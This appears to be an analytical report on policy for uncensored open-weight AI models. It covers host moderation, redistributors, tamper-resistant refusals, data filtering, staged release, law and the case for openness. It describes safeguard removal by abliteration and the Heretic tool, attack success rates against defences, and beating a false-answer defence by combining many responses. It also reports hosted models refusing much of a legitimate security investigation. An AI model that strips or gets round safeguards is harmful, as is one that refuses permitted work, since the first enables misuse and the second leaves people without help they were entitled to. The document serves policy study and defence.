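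The flaws that defenders can still fix are in the systems people attack. A browser company can repair a flaw no matter which model found it, and the repair protects users from both bored teenagers and professional criminals. But the repair has to reach users before someone uses a model such as GLM-5.3 to build an attack from it.

The easiest deterrent to identify is one that works through a person's audience. People who publish models or share deepfakes have an audience, and many of them seem to want one, but people who use a model alone don't.

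### Rules at Hugging Face, GitHub and Ollama

Hugging Face's content policy bans material that attempts to "transmit or generate malicious code", according to the policy archive ConductAtlas. One clause, which the archive labels as applying to Australian users, requires uploaders to minimise the risk that their content could help produce child abuse or pro-terrorist material. Hugging Face evidently doesn't read that clause strictly, since a strict reading would exclude many uncensored models, because a model that never refuses is more likely to produce such material.

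Hugging Face can remove content, suspend accounts, or "unrank" a model, which presumably makes it less prominent. It has used these powers unevenly. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models on the site in July had labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". In early October, Hugging Face removed one that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. It left up similar models, including others from the same account, and didn't answer questions about the difference. In *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, Transformer also found dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, which Hugging Face's policy forbids.

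Even the reporting system may encourage some people. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a model opens a public discussion. The mocking replies to one earlier complaint suggest that a publisher can enjoy the attention, which a private report would not give them.

Hugging Face has much more control over Spaces, the small applications that run on its website. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European watchdog AI Forensics asked each of the models behind the site's top image-editing Spaces to edit a picture of a woman to make her topless. It used an AI-generated picture to avoid harming anyone, and did not disguise the request. Seven of the nine models complied. In the Spaces that AI Forensics monitored, 73% of requests were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their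 output.

Hugging Face could filter these requests as the owner of a hosted model does, because they don't come from people running models privately. AI Forensics later built a prototype that automatically found Spaces capable of making such images. This is probably the clearest case of a host failing to use a control it has. Nvidia may soon have to deal with this, since it agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to Fortune's *It's official* (2026).

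GitHub prohibits projects that people design or promote for making child abuse images, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It considers a project's description, its links and the help its maintainers offer. GitHub introduced the rule in 2024 after a public consultation, then asked some existing projects to remove links to sites that spread non-consensual images. The rule doesn't mention removing a model's refusals, so a general tool for doing that, such as Heretic, can stay on the site.

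Ollama's *Terms of Service* require lawful use and let the company suspend people's access, but contain no rule about uncensored models. A suspended user could keep running any model already on their computer.

A rule based on a model's stated purpose is easy to evade, because the maker can write a blander description. The rule can still do some good, because beginners looking for a criminal tool would find the model harder to recognise, and the maker would lose the pleasure of giving it an alarming name.

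### Should hosts target the largest redistributors?

Many scattered people make uncensored models, but three accounts published about half of the repackaged copies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* therefore calls redistribution the narrowest point in the system. Low-skill users depend on these copies most, because they can't easily convert a model themselves. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards on their own, but that this is a long way from offering the results to everybody.

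Closing a large account would do little about copies people have already made, as the disappearance of Triangle104 showed. Somebody else could also take over the work, much of which is automated. Some booters were back within a day of a police takedown, but they had customers to win back. A volunteer who converts models for free may be less determined to return, but would also lose less by starting again under another name.

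When payment companies pressured Civitai into banning image models of real people, users organised on Discord to download the models and upload them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them. The payment companies had no leverage over these volunteers, who weren't charging anyone.

Lawful users would lose much more from the closure of some accounts than others. 10a Labs estimates that uncensored models made up 80% of what the largest redistributor published, 74% of Triangle104's output and 6% of the third-largest account's. The last figure looks too high, since 364 uncensored models out of more than 26,000 is about 1.4%. Closing that account would remove roughly 70 other models for each uncensored one. If the other two percentages are also too high, lawful users would lose more from closing those accounts than it seems.

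Even uncensored copies have lawful uses, and 10a Labs notes that acting against redistributors would affect commercial and hobbyist users whatever their intentions. A host could instead remove individual models that break its rules and hide the rest from rankings. Novelists could still find a hidden model by name, but its publisher would lose some of its audience. This would be cheap and easy to reverse, though nobody seems to have measured whether it works.

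### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can also try to train models so that their refusals survive tampering, but published results often overstate how well this works. *TamperBench* (2026), which tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, notes that researchers who invent a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of retraining. When other researchers attack the same kind of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps.

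One reason is that inventors tend to test a defence against the attack they had in mind. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tried abliteration on models that researchers had hardened against retraining. Young reports that, on one Llama model, the best of 96 variants of such an attack succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against these defences, and 99% of the time when the model had no extra defence.

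Another defence plants a false signal inside the model to mislead tools that look for the source of its refusals. According to Young, this cut the success rate of an attack using Heretic from 88.7% to 18%. But *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that the rate rose again to 65% once attackers allowed for the false signal. Anyone who builds that adjustment into a removal tool can pass it on to every user of the tool.

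Training a model on several kinds of safety data may make its refusals harder to remove. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of one small model that had been trained for safety in different ways. Versions that relied on a single method lost many of their refusals after abliteration, while a version that combined filtered data, cautionary rewrites of harmful text, warning labels and examples of refusal still refused most harmful requests. The test used only 50 harmful prompts and one simple form of abliteration, so it can't show how well a large model would resist a persistent attacker.

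Even weak defences could deter some people. The surge in uncensored models after Heretic's release suggests that having to make a modest effort had deterred many people. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. One successful attack is also enough to supply everyone else. If 1,000 people attack a well-defended model and 1% succeed, redistributors have ten versions to copy. People who enjoy a challenge may also prefer the model that is hardest to alter.

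### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model can provide less of it even without refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments). They were the most resistant in all but one comparison, and adding other safeguards made them more resistant.

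A free program can remove a model's refusals, but restoring knowledge that was filtered out of its training data takes a collection of the dangerous material, which a curious hobbyist is unlikely to have. Filtering suits biology better than hacking because few people need detailed knowledge of dangerous diseases at home, while a model trained without information about security flaws would be worse at programming and no use to defenders. Filtering also can't stop a user from giving the model a document that the filter removed, and it does nothing about models that are already public.

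Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, assumes that people will strip out a model's refusals and proposes training it to give convincing but wrong answers once they have. In tests on questions about chemical and biological hazards, seven of eight models passed. After an attack, between 51% and 90% of their answers contained an error that would make the procedure fail, according to an AI judge.

An attacker can get around the false answers by asking the same question many times and combining the responses. Combining 64 responses per question produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of questions on one model and 62.5% on another. The defence also fails if an unprotected copy of the same model is public. It would probably work best against people who can't check what they read, which describes most low-skill users. It would work less well against hacking, where anyone can run the code and see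 what happens. An honest researcher who removed the refusals would also get false answers. Russinovich acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how to ensure that a wrong answer is safe.

### Delaying or withholding a release

The most dependable way to keep people from altering a model is not to publish its weights. Developers can also publish in stages, starting with a smaller or hosted version and watching how people misuse it. For example, OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the full model in November, but two computer science graduates had published their own copy by August.

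The same problem limits delays today. If every open-weight developer waited another six months, defenders would have about a year instead of half a year to prepare for a new hacking ability. If one developer waited but a competitor didn't, defenders would gain almost nothing. A restriction in the United States alone would do little about Chinese models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

A developer also needs to know what people could turn a model into, and few have tried to find out. As of August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* had identified only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it to be harmful as a test before releasing it. More such tests would at least show which releases are worth delaying. They would be especially useful for biology, where delaying a release could prevent much more harm than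 delaying a model that writes rude stories.

### What the law covers

Breaking into a computer is a crime whichever tool someone uses, so new laws have mostly dealt with images. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish or threaten to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made images. Since May 2026, websites that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

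The Act doesn't ban the models, or making an image of an adult and keeping it private, which is a large gap. But it does cover sharing, which seems to be most of the fun. People who make deepfakes often share them to get a laugh or impress friends, and a friend who receives one can report it, much as Sven Jaschan's acquaintances reported him.

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Unusually, it covers people who alter a model at home and never publish it. Police would still have to find the model, probably while searching a device for another reason. The ban would not cover an ordinary uncensored chatbot, because nobody designed it to produce such images.

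The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and someone who modifies a model can acquire them too. Under guidance that the European Commission issued in July 2025, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model that took 3 million hours to train on a particular chip, that means more than 1 million hours on the same chip. Removing safeguards with Heretic can take minutes, so the duties don't apply to practically anyone who does it.

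The original developers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they release the weights. Regulators could use that duty to ask them to test how well their models resist tampering, or to filter the training data. This would be more effective than pursuing individual hobbyists, most of whom have harmed nobody.

Developers can also set conditions through licences. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* bind anyone who modifies or distributes the older Gemma models, though Gemma 4 has a separate licence. Licences deter people who can be identified and have something to lose, such as the Heretic developers who complied with Meta's legal notice, but not people who use anonymous accounts.

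### The case for open release

All of these measures burden people who do nothing wrong. The best example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 attack on its systems, in which Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to study more than 17,000 recorded actions. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords in it, from leaving the company. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

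Privacy matters to ordinary users as well. Someone can ask a model running on their own computer about an illness or a divorce without any company keeping a record. Criminals benefit from the same lack of logs, and no measure can take away their privacy without also taking away everyone else's.

Researchers need a model's weights to find out how its safeguards work and fail. Young could compare ten original models because anyone could download them, and much of the evidence that some defences are weak comes from similar tests. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about uncensored models.

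The argument about competition is harder to separate from financial interests. In July 2026, as the United States debated restricting open-weight models, Microsoft organised an open letter arguing that they strengthen competition and spread the benefits of AI. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 235 companies signed the letter, which also described relying only on closed models as "not inherently safe". That is a fair point, since the amateur who broke into 14 companies used hosted models. But one signatory, Nvidia, profits from openness because it sells the chips that people run models on. The leading closed laboratories would profit from restrictions, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused them of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

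These benefits are a strong reason not to ban open-weight models in general, but they don't depend on training every model on every subject. Leaving out material on how to make a disease more contagious would cause no loss to a novelist or a divorcing couple, while leaving out everything about hacking would make a model much less useful to security teams. The case for restriction is therefore strongest in biology, where the possible harm is greatest and lawful home users have the least to lose.

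The table shows which people each measure could affect. "Making" includes removing a model's safeguards.

| Measure | Stage | Motives it could affect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing models and closing accounts | Publishing, and use by low-skill users | Status, belonging | Copies survive, and people upload them elsewhere |
| Hiding models from rankings | Publishing | Status | Nobody has measured the effect |
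| Filters on applications that hosts run | Using | Amusement, sexual gratification, revenge | Doesn't affect private use |
| Refusals that resist tampering | Making | Curiosity, amusement | One success supplies everyone, and challenge-seekers may try harder |
| Filtering training data | Harm | All, including malice | Unsuited to hacking, and too late for existing models |
| False answers after tampering | Using | All, mainly among low-skill users | Experts can check the answers |
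| Delaying or withholding release | All stages | All | Other developers may not wait |
| Laws against sharing sexual deepfakes | Using | Amusement, status, revenge | Private images of adults often stay legal |
| Laws against tools for child abuse images | Making, publishing, using | Sexual gratification, money | Police have to find the tool |
| EU duties on people who modify models | Making, publishing | Hardly any | The threshold is far too high for safeguard removal |
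| Faster security updates for targets | Harm | All | Many people install updates late |
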